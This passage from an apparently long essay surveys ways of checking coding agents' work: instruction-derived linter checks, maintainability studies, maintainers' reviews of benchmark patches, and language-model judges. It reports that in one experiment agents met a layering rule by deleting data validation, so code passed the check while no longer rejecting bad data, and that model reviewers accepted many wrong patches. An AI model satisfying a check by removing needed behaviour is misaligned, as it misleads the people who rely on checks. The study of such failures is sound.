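Some of the design constraints that Yu and colleagues use as examples could be checked automatically, although they argue that such constraints can't be executed like tests. In one example, a Django function that locks a file should catch only BlockingIOError, the error raised when the lock isn't immediately available. An agent's patch caught every OSError, a much broader category that includes unrelated faults. A linter rule could check which errors the function catches, or a test could trigger a different error and confirm that the function doesn't hide it.

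The Django bug that produced duplicate results is a more complicated case. A test on PostgreSQL could have caught the fault in the first fix, a call to distinct(), without any judgment about design. Reviewers later considered two alternatives. One, dict.fromkeys(), removes duplicates in Python after the database returns them. The other, Exists(), has the database check only whether a matching record exists, and it became the lasting fix. A test on a large table could compare their speed and memory use. Someone would still have to decide which databases Django must support, how slow is too slow, and which version later developers would find easier to follow.

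A "design violation" in SWE-Shield can be a bug that nobody tested for, a measurable drawback, or a matter of judgment. The benchmark's scores don't separate these, and better tests or linter rules might catch a substantial share of the violations.

### Turning instructions into checks

Many projects now give agents a file of written instructions, often called AGENTS.md, but agents don't always follow the instructions. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a system in which language models turn each instruction into a check. The system produced 788 checks of four kinds for 12 Python projects. The examples here come from the instructions for Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor.

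| What the check examines | Number | Example of an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Commands the agent runs | 296 | Never compile the code with "npm run compile" |
| Patterns in the source code | 241 | Put parentheses around a function's parameters only when necessary |
| File locations and imports | 158 | Keep to the layered folder structure |
| The purpose of the code | 93 | Don't use another component's storage keys to change that component |

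The first three kinds are deterministic. ContextCov blocks a command by putting a small program of the same name where the computer will find it first, and that program blocks the forbidden version. The last kind needs a language model, because you can't tell from imports or file names which component a storage key belongs to. ContextCov treats the model's verdicts as warnings and doesn't block the change.

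By this count, 88% of the checks are deterministic, but the figure probably overstates how much of a typical instruction file can be converted. The projects' old versions had no instruction files, so Sharma had a language model write them from contributor guides, linter settings and automated build configurations. Many of the rules were therefore already machine-readable. Files that developers write by hand may contain more advice like "keep the design simple".

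The conversion also introduces errors. Sharma ran the checks on the projects' existing code and found 5,435 possible violations. Human annotators examined a sample of 384 and judged 82.8% to be real, so about one in six was a false reject. The study has no matching estimate of false accepts.

A check for Visual Studio Code shows how such errors arise. The instruction file lists four subfolders of the "workbench" folder and describes what each contains. ContextCov turned this description into a rule that forbids files anywhere else in the folder. But Sharma's own example mentions existing code in a fifth subfolder, "common", which the rule would reject. ContextCov also deliberately interprets ambiguous instructions strictly. For example, it interprets "Use pnpm" as a ban on three competing tools throughout the project, even if the developer meant only one part of it. Sharma argues that developers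 can correct a false reject by making the instruction more precise, whereas false accepts build up unnoticed.

Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 programming tasks with an agent running GPT-5.2. When the agent got feedback from the checks, 88.3% of its final patches had no violations, compared with 67.0% when it had only the written instructions and 50.3% when a language model criticized its work. These figures come from ContextCov's own checks, so the agent that could correct its work against them had an advantage. On the tasks' official tests, which are a more independent measure, the agent resolved 57.3% of tasks with ContextCov, 53.0% with the instructions alone and 52.3% with the model's criticism, so following the rules at least didn't prevent it from fixing bugs.

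### What share of review comments could become rules

Code reviews are a broader sample of what developers want, because reviewers can object to anything. *Evaluating How Static Analysis Tools Can Reduce Code Review Effort* (Singh, Sekar and colleagues, 2017) compared 274 review comments from 23 Java projects with the warnings of PMD, a popular analyzer. PMD's warnings covered the same issue as the reviewer's comment in 43 cases, or 15.7%. PMD gave 735 warnings, so most matched no comment.

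Singh and colleagues proposed four new rules that would cover nearly 17% more of the comments. One rule, which accounts for 18 comments, is a general category for each project's preferred practices. It includes complaints that names weren't descriptive enough, which no simple pattern can check.

Mehrpour and LaToza asked how much any static analyzer could catch if someone wrote the right rules. Their estimate of up to three quarters comes from 1,323 review comments in about 400 projects. Simple tools could cover about half of all the comments, with syntax-tree patterns covering 25.7% and style checkers 25.6%. Architecture rules could cover 4.5%, and duplicate-code detectors 2.1%.

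Mehrpour and LaToza call the 76% total an optimistic upper bound because it counts every comment that a checkable rule could cover. In one review, for example, a developer asked a colleague to move a sorting function to another file. The researchers restated this as a general rule that a function belongs in a utility class if it uses only its own inputs and other utility functions. A linter could check that, but it would probably also reject many functions that developers have good reason to keep beside the code that uses them. The study didn't measure how many false rejects such rules would cause. The two researchers also agreed only moderately on which kind of tool each comment needed.

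The other 24% of comments depended on human judgment. About half of these were about maintainability, such as a name that didn't fit the variable's purpose or hard-to-follow code with no explanation. Others were about what the program should do. One reviewer wanted users to have a few seconds to undo a rejection before it became final. Another thought the program had logged an event at the wrong level, given how much the event mattered to users.

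An experiment suggests that general-purpose tools still miss most violations of project-specific rules. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted 31 defects in changes to ten open-source projects. Most broke a project's own rules, for example by adding a command without its required test. Nine free tools with default settings detected eight. CodeAssure, a commercial checker, detected all 31, but Wynter's company sells it and Wynter's team planted the defects.

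The experiment also measured how much agents benefit from such checks. Agents running Claude Fable 5.1 reviewed and repaired each change, either alone or with CodeAssure's report of where each violation was and what the repair should achieve. They produced a repair that compiled and kept the new feature in 45% of attempts alone and 93% with the report. Even without the report, they repaired 14 of 15 defects that were visible in the code itself. Wynter concludes that discovering a project's rules accounts for more of the difficulty than following them. The vendor has the same interest in this result, but other checkers could provide similar reports.

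An incomplete check can make an agent's work worse. One change had broken four calls to the same function, and CodeAssure reported only one of them. In four of five attempts, the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed that call and stopped. Without the report, it fixed all four every time.

### Making a decision and enforcing it

Developers can turn a design decision into a deterministic check if the decision is visible in the code's names, file locations, imports, or function calls. Each check enforces only part of the decision.

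| Decision | What a check can enforce | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Clients know nothing about services | Client files don't import service files | Whether these layers suit the application |
| The server uses one logging function | Server files don't call console.log | Which events are worth logging |
| The locking function ignores one kind of error | The code catches only BlockingIOError | Whether it is safe to ignore that error |
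| All pages request data in the same way | Pages don't contact the server directly | Whether one page needs something different |
| Functions do one thing | No function exceeds a set length | Whether the smaller pieces make sense |

The check in the last row is the weakest, because length is only a stand-in for what the developer wants. In the other rows, the check follows directly from the design decision. An agent can then apply that decision to hundreds of files, and nobody has to look for violations by hand.

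A linter can't determine whether a design decision was good. Whether an abstraction is apt depends on which parts of the program will change together, which may not be clear until they change, and whether a feature is needed depends on the users. A team can write a rule that forbids a second parser, but somebody first has to notice that two pieces of code do the same job and decide that they should stay the same. Sometimes they shouldn't, because two reports that calculate totals identically today may need different tax rules next year.

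Code can also follow a rule without serving the rule's purpose. In two of the Python changes that Wynter tested, a file that defined a data format imported code from a layer above it, which broke a layering rule. The file needed that import to validate the data. In 21 repairs, agents removed the import by deleting the validation, so the code followed the rule but the program no longer rejected bad data.

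The opposite problem is that following a rule is sometimes worse than breaking it. Teams can write predictable exceptions into the rule, as Böckeler did when she exempted the clients' tests, but they can't list the rest in advance. She let her agents make exceptions as they worked, as long as each one left a visible trace in the code, such as a raised limit or a suppressed warning with a reason. Those exceptions turned out to be a good place to start when she reviewed the agents' work.

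## Maintainability: how hard the next change will be

Teams enforce many structural rules to keep code easy to change. ISO 25010, the international standard for software quality, calls this property maintainability and defines it as how effectively and efficiently people can modify a product to improve it, correct it or adapt it to new conditions (Borg, Hewett et al., *Echoes of AI*, 2025).

To compare two versions of a program, a team needs something more exact, such as the expected cost of the next change:

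> expected cost of code *c* = Σ P(*r*) × cost(*c*, *r*, *m*), summed over all possible requests *r*

Here P(*r*) is the probability that *r* is the next request, and *m* is the person or agent who makes the change. The effort is an average over attempts, since the same maintainer might need one hour on one attempt and three on another. Code with a lower total is more maintainable.

A checker that inspects today's code has access only to *c*. Suppose an agent offers two versions of the customer export. Version A writes out each column separately, and version B builds the file from a list of column definitions. Adding a column takes three hours in A and one hour in B. Splitting the export into one file per region takes two hours in A and six in B. If 80% of requests are for new columns and the rest are for regional files, a change takes an average of 2.8 hours in A and 2.0 in B. If the shares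 are reversed, the averages are 2.2 hours in A and 5.0 in B. Which version is better therefore depends on the mix of requests, even though the code is the same.

If one version were easier to change for every plausible request, it wouldn't matter how likely each request was. But someone would still have to know how hard each change would be, which depends on the maintainer and on what the team counts as difficulty.

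### The maintainer and the measure of cost

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their code, and others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. All of them then added features to their own code without the agent.

The agent users did much worse on questions about their own code. They added the new features slightly more accurately on average, but only because they started from better first versions. Among students whose first versions were equally accurate, the agent users added the features less accurately. The two groups' code also differed in other ways, so the study can't fully separate the effect of code quality from the effect of the student's understanding. It suggests that a program can be harder to change when its maintainer reviewed the code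 but didn't write it.

Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, found that cleaner code didn't make an agent fail less often but did make its work slightly less costly, so whether the cleaner code counts as more maintainable depends on the measure. They used agents to make six pairs of code bases. The two versions in each pair behaved identically, but one had far more warnings from SonarQube, a static analyzer sold by the researchers' employer. Claude Code attempted each of 33 tasks ten times on both versions. It passed the hidden tests equally often on both, but on the cleaner code it used 7% to 8% fewer tokens (the units of text that models process and companies bill for) and returned to files it had already edited 34% less often.

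### Complexity, duplication and size

Since nobody can compute the expected cost directly, programmers use stand-ins that a program can calculate from the code. The best known is cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976. For an ordinary function, it is the number of decision points, such as "if" statements and loops, plus one:

```
def shipping(order):
    if order.total >= 50:
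        return 0
    if order.country == "US":
        return 5
    return 15
```

This function has two decisions, so its cyclomatic complexity is 3, one for each possible shipping price. Putting the country check inside a check for orders under $50 could give the same behavior, and the cyclomatic complexity would still be 3. Cognitive complexity, a newer measure, adds a penalty for nesting because nested code is harder to follow. It is 2 for the version above and 3 for the nested one.

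Other stand-ins include the number of lines, the share of duplicated lines, and Halstead volume, which depends on how many operators and operands the code contains. The Maintainability Index combines several measures into one score.

These numbers could still predict how hard a change will be if complicated code is harder to change for most requests and most maintainers. There is some evidence for this. Borg and colleagues cite their own earlier work on CodeHealth, a score that penalizes more than 25 patterns that make code hard to read. Lower scores were associated with higher maintenance costs and more defects. However, the lead author works for the company that sells CodeHealth. The correlation could also arise because the files that implement the most functionality tend to be both the most complex and the most often changed, in which case simplifying them might not reduce maintenance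 costs.

The measures also give conflicting results for agents' code. In *SWE-CI*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared successful solutions by 20 models with the developers' own code. Fifteen of the models did better than the developers on Pylint, a linter, but all 20 did worse on the Maintainability Index. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' code is superficially clean but harder to maintain, which follows only if the index predicts how hard code is to maintain. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that code probably written by AI resembles human code on structural measures, but that commits involving AI need more follow-up changes.

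### The same task on human and agent code

A more direct approach is to attempt a later change and observe the result. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) did this with a system called CodeThread, using tasks from SWE-bench Verified and three similar benchmarks. CodeThread removes the bodies of certain functions and has an agent rewrite them from a description. This gives two versions of the program, one with the developers' functions and one with the agent's. An agent running the same model then attempts the benchmark's original task on each version.

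For a fair comparison, both versions should behave alike at the start. CodeThread therefore keeps the agent's version only if, like the developers' version, it passes the tests for existing features and fails the tests for the new task.

The benchmarks had 1,377 suitable tasks, of which 406 passed this filter for all four models tested. Agents succeeded less often on agent-written code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, from 45% to 32%, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. Pooling the published results for the 406 tasks gives an average drop of about 5.5 points. The average drop was nearly 10 points for GLM 4.7 and about 6 each for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and MiniMax M2.5, while GPT-5 solved the same number of tasks on both versions.

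To look for an explanation, Patel and colleagues analyzed 405 cases in which the agent succeeded on only one of the two versions. Differences in input validation and error handling between the two starting versions predicted which one it succeeded on, but differences in cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity, Halstead volume and size didn't. For example, the developers' function might raise an error when a value is missing, while the agent's function substitutes an empty value and continues. When the agent's code had a difference of this kind, the odds that only the developers' version led to success were 1.83 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 2.92.

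The result for the complexity measures is imprecise. The interval for cyclomatic complexity runs from 0.53 to 1.61, so complexity could have a large effect in either direction. All the factors together explained only a small part of the outcomes.

A language model then examined 262 of the cases in which only the developers' version led to success. It traced the failed test to a difference in the agent's starting code in 54 cases (20.6%). It classified 74.4% of the failures as unrelated to that difference, and their causes remain unknown.

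### Building on an agent's own changes

In CodeThread, agents rewrite existing functions. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that make one real change after another. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent attempts the second and third changes twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of its own. Hidden tests check the results.

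Pan and colleagues ran five coding systems with two models each, which gave 1,996 pairs of attempts. The agents' success rate on the later tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own changes, and all ten combinations of system and model showed a loss. The gap grew to 14.0 points when the final code also had to pass the tests for the earlier tasks.

In 68% of the pairs, the agent's starting code already failed some of those earlier tests. In those pairs, the agents solved the new task 7.6 percentage points less often than they did from the developers' code. These pairs account for roughly nine tenths of the overall drop in new tasks solved.

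In one case, Claude Code had to add a function that reads a set of code changes from text. The function it wrote split the text into lines and lost the line endings, so it failed its hidden tests. When the next task called for similar behavior elsewhere, the agent reused the faulty logic and failed again. The agent solved that task when it started from the developers' version instead. A visible test of the first function could have exposed the fault before the agent built on it.

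The disadvantage of starting from the agent's own code disappeared when that code passed all the earlier tests and didn't already solve the next task. In these 619 pairs, agents that started from their own code were 2.7 points more likely to complete the new task with all earlier tests still passing (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 6.1). Counting only the new task, they were 1.1 points less likely to succeed, with an interval that includes a disadvantage of up to 3.8 points. The data are therefore consistent with no disadvantage, but they don't rule out a small one.

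Code can fail an earlier test without being faulty. About 26% of the inherited failures involved missing names or mismatched function signatures, and some of those tests may have required the exact names the developers chose, as the get_annotation test did. However, the agents still lost 4.4 points on new tasks when the inherited code ran but gave wrong results.

### Why the two studies differ

Both studies examined agent code that had passed the earlier tests. CodeThread still found an average loss of about 5.5 points, but SWE-Maintain found no measurable loss.

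CodeThread's filter may explain some of the difference. Many of its new tasks involve fixing a bug in the developers' original function. If an agent avoids the bug when it rewrites the function, its version passes the new tests before the new task begins, so CodeThread discards that version and keeps those that reproduce the bug. This could make agent code look worse than it is. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may bias the sample, but report that agents often passed the new tests by accident. SWE-Maintain's comparison is also selective, because it covers only cases where the agent had already succeeded at the earlier tasks, and those cases are probably easier.

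The two studies also use different standards for deciding that code is equivalent. SWE-Maintain's hidden tests check the behavior the agent just added, and reviewers confirmed that each test follows from the instructions. CodeThread relies on the project's existing tests, which may barely cover the rewritten functions. If the new task is a bug fix, those tests had missed at least one fault. CodeThread's "equivalent" versions can therefore have more untested differences.

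Size may matter as well. Half of SWE-Maintain's projects have fewer than about 1,750 lines of Python, and the typical change affects one file. An agent can read most of such a project before it starts, so a confusing layout may not hinder it much. The new tasks from SWE-Bench Pro change about five files on average, and three of CodeThread's four models had their largest drop on that benchmark.

SWE-Maintain also used newer models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Since the studies have no model in common, their results can't show which of these differences matters most.

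A good part of what looks like poor maintainability is therefore untested behavior. In SWE-Maintain it could be nearly all of the problem, while in CodeThread the traced cases make up about a fifth of the failures examined. Tests could catch such faults when the agent first writes the code if someone knows which behavior matters, but a developer who never considered missing values won't write a test for them.

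Even good tests of each task can miss some problems. In another SWE-Maintain case, the agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3, which lacks Python 2's xrange function. The developer defined a replacement for the whole file, while the agent changed only the calls in one function. Both versions passed the tests for this task and the next. The developers later added code that used xrange again, which worked in their version but crashed in the agent's. A linter that reports undefined names could have caught this, but only once the later code existed. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the agent, because the developers wrote the later code for their own version.

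### Longer sequences of changes

Three changes may be too few for small design problems to add up. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents write 36 programs from scratch and extend each one in stages, for a total of 196 stages. The agents chose the internal design and never saw the tests. The best of 15 models, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the stages, and no model completed a whole program.

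Orlanski and colleagues also measured "structural erosion", the share of a program's complexity that is in its most complex functions. They weight each function by its cyclomatic complexity times the square root of its number of lines, and erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 12 and 100 lines, and three with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function weighs 120 and the small ones 20 each, so erosion is 120/180, or 67%. Splitting the large function in half would reduce erosion to zero, even if a developer then had to read both halves to understand either.

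Erosion rose over time in 77% of the agents' programs and in 53% of a comparison sample of 473 open-source Python projects. The comparison is loose, because no human developers attempted the 36 programs. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240, with nearly identical code for each of seven options.

It is also unclear whether erosion made the later stages harder. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 to avoid needless code, average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21. But the share of stages that passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%, and the average cost per stage rose from $1.51 to $1.68. The extra instructions may have made the agent worse at getting the program right, which could hide a benefit of lower erosion. Still, code with less erosion brought no visible savings within three to eight stages.

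The SWE-CI benchmark covers longer periods of development in real projects, with its 100 original tasks spanning an average of 233 days and 71 commits each. Agents start from the old code and work toward a later version in up to 20 rounds. After each round, the benchmark calculates how much of the gap in passing tests they have closed. Chen and colleagues combine these scores into a weighted average called EvoScore, in which round *i* has weight γⁱ, so later rounds count more if γ is above 1.

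The choice of γ can change the ranking. Suppose one agent scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 in three rounds, and another scores 0.6 each time. The steady agent wins by 0.60 to 0.53 with γ = 1, but loses by 0.69 to 0.60 with γ = 2. Several companies' models moved up or down the ranking as Chen and colleagues varied γ.

Most of the 20 models tested on SWE-CI got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking a test that had passed before. Only two models, both Claude Opus, did so in more than half. But the agents were told not to run any tests, so an agent with a normal test suite would probably leave broken tests less often. SWE-CI also has no matching runs that start from developers' intermediate versions, so a low score could reflect a hard task or a weak model as easily as code that had become difficult to change.

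### Human maintainers

Borg and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a Java web application, some with AI assistants and some without. In the second, different developers, working without AI assistants, each extended a randomly assigned solution from the first.

The new developers took a median of 136 minutes on the AI-assisted code and 173 minutes on the code written without AI. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.56), and its 95% confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with the AI-assisted code. The result is less certain because some participants took breaks and had to estimate their own times, and because only a third of those assigned to the second phase submitted a valid solution.

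The experiment ran in late 2024, before autonomous coding agents were common, and the developers with AI assistance mostly used tools such as GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT. It is therefore weak evidence about code that an agent wrote and nobody read closely.

### Later changes as a measurement

CodeThread and SWE-Maintain make part of maintainability measurable with deterministic checks. Once a team has chosen the starting code, the request and the tests, each finished attempt gets the same pass or fail result every time it is checked. These tests can catch problems that no complexity measure describes, such as a silently replaced value, and they don't penalize unusual code that is easy to extend.

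Attempts still vary, so even with identical starting code, the two sets of runs in SWE-Maintain had success rates 1.8 points apart on the first task. If about half of all attempts succeed, a team would need roughly 1,250 attempts on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5.6-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. About 40 attempts on each would be enough for a 30-point difference. Replaying changes is therefore more practical for comparing agents across many projects, or for finding serious design problems, than for judging an ordinary pull request.

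The result also depends on which changes the team replays. Pan and colleagues found that an agent's earlier work was more likely to help if it had touched the functions the next task needed. The team can't know which functions those are until the next request arrives. Past requests are a reasonable sample of future ones in a stable project, but a poor one if the company is about to enter a new market.

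A team could instead wait and record what happens to merged code, but this evidence arrives months late and is hard to interpret. Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, found that developers changed agent-written files less often than human-written ones. This could mean the files were sound, few people used them, or developers were reluctant to change them.

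Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tracked 854,139 lines from 215 projects to see how soon someone modified them. When they treated every line as independent, code from the autonomous agent Devin was modified sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses across projects. This fell to three, no more than expected by chance, once they accounted for lines in the same project often changing together. Code from agents that developers supervised, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code.

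For the customer export, a team could get an answer earlier by asking the sales manager what is likely to come next. If the manager expects requests for more columns, the team could have an agent add several plausible ones to versions A and B before choosing between them. The team could then compare which attempts passed the tests and how much time and how many tokens they took. If the next request is for regional files instead, the team may still have chosen the wrong version.

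## Review by people and by language models

A developer who has maintained the customer export for two years might guess whether the sales manager will ask for new columns or regional files, perhaps because she remembers that the company once tried regional files and dropped them. A fixed check can include such knowledge only if someone has already written it as a condition, but a reviewer can decide what matters about a change after reading it.

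Suppose the agent's pull request for the export passes every check. The reviewer knows that the sales team will use the file to phone customers, and she notices that the spreadsheet program will strip the leading zeros from the phone numbers. She objects to the background queue because the team removed a similar one last year after it kept failing at night. The agent also left out the comment that should be at the top of every file and bypassed the shared function for reading customer records. She ignores the missing comment because nobody writes those anymore, but she insists that the agent use the shared function because it keeps each business's data separate.

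These objections all take judgment, but a language model could raise them too if it had the same information. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* instructs a model to study a project's structure and coding style before writing criteria for grading a patch, but not to look at the version history, which might contain the official solution. This restriction makes sense in a benchmark, but a team reviewing new work could let the model read the history and learn about last year's queue.

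A human reviewer is harder to replace with a language model when the review depends on information nobody wrote down or requires a decision. For example, the manager decides whether refunds reduce "total purchases". A model may predict her decision well, but her actual decision determines which total is correct.

### Maintainers' verdicts on patches that passed

In March 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published a comparison of SWE-bench Verified's tests with the judgment of maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. Two were from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one was from Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one was from pytest, a testing tool. They reviewed 296 patches by five models. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed.

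METR put the patches in private copies of the projects on GitHub and asked the maintainers to review them as they normally would. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave a main reason. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and didn't tell the maintainers who had written each patch. The maintainers may still have recognized some of the human-written patches, or guessed an author from the style of the code. They couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks, so METR told them that the patches had passed tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favored the agents.

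The maintainers were much stricter than the tests. If a patch that failed the tests counts as rejected, the agents' average acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below their test pass rate. But the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches, so METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68. This reduced the gap to 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. The two gaps imply that about 58% of the agents' attempts passed the tests and about 23% also satisfied a maintainer, or about 33% after the adjustment.

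Some rejections were for code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's standards. In other cases, the patch didn't fix the reported problem, or it broke something else. So part of the gap comes from faulty behavior, which better tests might have caught. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

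The agents had one attempt at each task, while human contributors usually revise their work after review. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what agents can do, and expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems. The issues were also old and mostly small, and the human-written patches averaged about 17 lines. No model in the study was newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the acceptance rates don't describe current agents.

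There is little evidence on whether the gap is growing. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test pass rate, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

The gap also varied by project, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. One maintainer reviewed all of the pytest patches, so the larger gap there may be due to weaker tests or a stricter reviewer.

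### When reviewers disagree

The 68% figure roughly measures the noise in the maintainers' decisions, since their projects had already accepted all 47 human-written patches. Changed standards and the missing automated checks could each explain some of the rejections. Much of the disagreement seems to have been about finishing touches. On average, the maintainers rated these patches as 90% of the way to mergeable, and they rated about 85% of the patches as at least 80% of the way there. When METR used 80% as the pass mark for the agents' patches, the agents' pass rate was still 23.8 percentage points lower than on the tests, before any adjustment.

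The 68% comes from a sample of 47, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. At those two limits, the adjusted gap would be about 15 or 29 points.

Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. They accepted about 39% of the agents' patches that had passed the tests, so under this assumption about 57% (39/68) deserved to be merged. If maintainers instead accept one in ten bad patches, the share *q* that deserved to be merged satisfies 0.68*q* + 0.10(1 − *q*) = 0.39, which gives 50%. To measure how often maintainers accept bad patches, METR would have needed patches known to be bad, not just good human-written ones.

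No two maintainers in the main comparison reviewed the same patch, so the study doesn't directly measure how often they disagree. *SWE-sweep* (2026), which builds a set of bugs for testing agents, had four people review the same 50 bugs. All four said that any reasonable fix would pass the hidden tests for 47 of the bugs, and three of the four said so for the other three. They also all agreed, for every bug, on whether changes to the tests preserved the existing expectations. The bugs had already passed a filter for these criteria, which makes agreement more likely. Still, the reviewers nearly always agreed about reasonable fixes, a question that takes judgment because a reviewer has to imagine fixes that nobody has written.

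So needing judgment and being a matter of opinion are different things. When competent reviewers do disagree, the remedy depends on the cause:

- One of them may have made a mistake. DoorDash, a delivery company, asked its engineers to label possible problems in their own pull requests and found the labels "frequently wrong". The engineers missed real issues and accepted weak claims. More evidence can settle such a case.
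- They may mean different things by a word such as "readable". The team can then write down a narrower criterion.
- They may want different things. One maintainer may prefer a short function and another a general one, even if they agree on every fact about both.

In the last case, no single set P of acceptable changes exists until someone with the authority to choose it does so. A check can still be wrong about changes that competent reviewers would all accept or all reject, but its error rate on contested changes depends on whose opinion counts as correct.

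Adding reviewers corrects only some review errors. If three reviewers each independently accept a good patch 68% of the time, a majority will accept it 76% of the time. With five reviewers, this rises to 81%. A majority vote doesn't help if all the reviewers overlook the same fault.

Real merge decisions are even harder to use as a measure of quality, because they also depend on who submitted the change. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' attempts to make programs faster. Past merge rates and track records were better at explaining which changes were merged than any group of measures of the changes themselves. Including a test made no detectable difference to whether a change was merged. In five projects, developers merged 61% of human pull requests that nobody else had approved, but only 12% of such pull requests from agents. This may be partly because many human contributors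 have permission to merge their own work.

### How a language model judges code

The simplest model judge gets a prompt containing the request, the patch and a question about the patch. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) includes a judge that compares a patch with a known solution and rates it from 1 to 5. A 5 means the two are functionally equivalent, a 3 means the patch solves part of the problem, and a 1 means it fails. This works for benchmarks, which have known solutions, but not for a team that needs the patch because it has no solution yet.

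Other judges use a rubric, a list of criteria that the judge marks separately. A rubric for the customer export might contain these items:

- A business can export only its own customers.
- The totals come from the function that the invoices use.
- The change adds no background service that the export can do without.

A rubric makes a verdict easier to dispute, because a developer can see where the patch lost points. But the person or model writing the rubric can overlook a requirement, so the specification gap remains. A total score can also hide a fatal fault. A patch that meets nine of ten items gets 90%, even if the item it fails is the rule against showing one business another's customers.

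RAND, a research organization, compared five ways of having a model judge apply a rubric, including splitting the rubric into separate criteria and automatically improving the judge's prompt. RAND warns that existing model judges can be biased, lack robustness and disagree with experts, particularly in specialized fields.

A team can also let a judge abstain. *MathlibPR* (2026) asks models whether proposed additions to Mathlib are ready to merge. Lean can check a proof, but not whether the library's maintainers will want it. The judge answers "merge-ready", "not merge-ready" or "uncertain", rates the proposal on eight criteria, and lists the smallest changes it would require. A team could send the uncertain cases to a person, which helps only if the model tends to answer "uncertain" in cases it would otherwise get wrong.

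### How often model judges are right

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models as reviewers of 90 agent-written patches for Django. All 90 had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, but the researchers labeled 55 of them wrong, nearly all for failing a stronger set of tests. The reviewers could read the code and run their own tests, but had no access to the internet, the official fix or the tests behind the labels. Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers.

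| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted, out of 55 (low / medium / high effort) | Correct patches rejected, out of 35 (low / medium / high effort) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 / 26 / 25 | 2 / 2 / 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36 / 33 / 27 | 2 / 3 / 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43 / 35 / 28 | 2 / 7 / 4 |

Even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches. Low effort was worse partly because the models sometimes skipped their step-by-step reasoning, and every review without it ended in acceptance. Opus skipped it 18 times at low effort, including for six wrong patches.

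Such a reviewer can still be useful because it rarely rejects good work. Shen and colleagues estimate that 16.7% of Django patches that pass the benchmark's tests are wrong. If incoming patches are wrong at that rate and Opus reviews them at high effort, about 78.6% of all patches are correct and accepted (0.833 × 33/35), and about 7.6% are wrong and accepted (0.167 × 25/55). About 91% of the accepted patches are then correct, up from 83% without a reviewer.

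The 45% may overstate how often the reviewers missed something that mattered. A model that examined the labels judged that the issue clearly required the tested behavior for only six of the 55 wrong patches. It judged that the issue didn't require that behavior for 32 others, so the reviewers may have been right to accept some of those. Every reviewer did best on the six clear cases, but six patches are too few for a reliable error rate. In SWE-Shield, model judges that checked patches against design constraints agreed with experts on about four in five patches.

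The reviewers may also have seen the answers in training. Given only an issue's text, Opus reproduced 67% of the lines in the official fix that the issue didn't contain. Remembering the fix doesn't seem to have helped it catch errors. Opus accepted 34 of 48 wrong patches in reviews that relied on its memory of the fix, compared with 54 of 117 in its other reviews. The patches in the two groups may have differed in difficulty, so memory isn't necessarily the cause of the higher acceptance rate. These results may not carry over to a company's private code, which a model is less likely to have seen.

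Shen and colleagues cite earlier research that found model judges favor longer answers, answers in certain positions, and their own output. Their experiment can't test whether judges prefer model-written code, because agents wrote all 90 patches.

### Experts grade models on their own work

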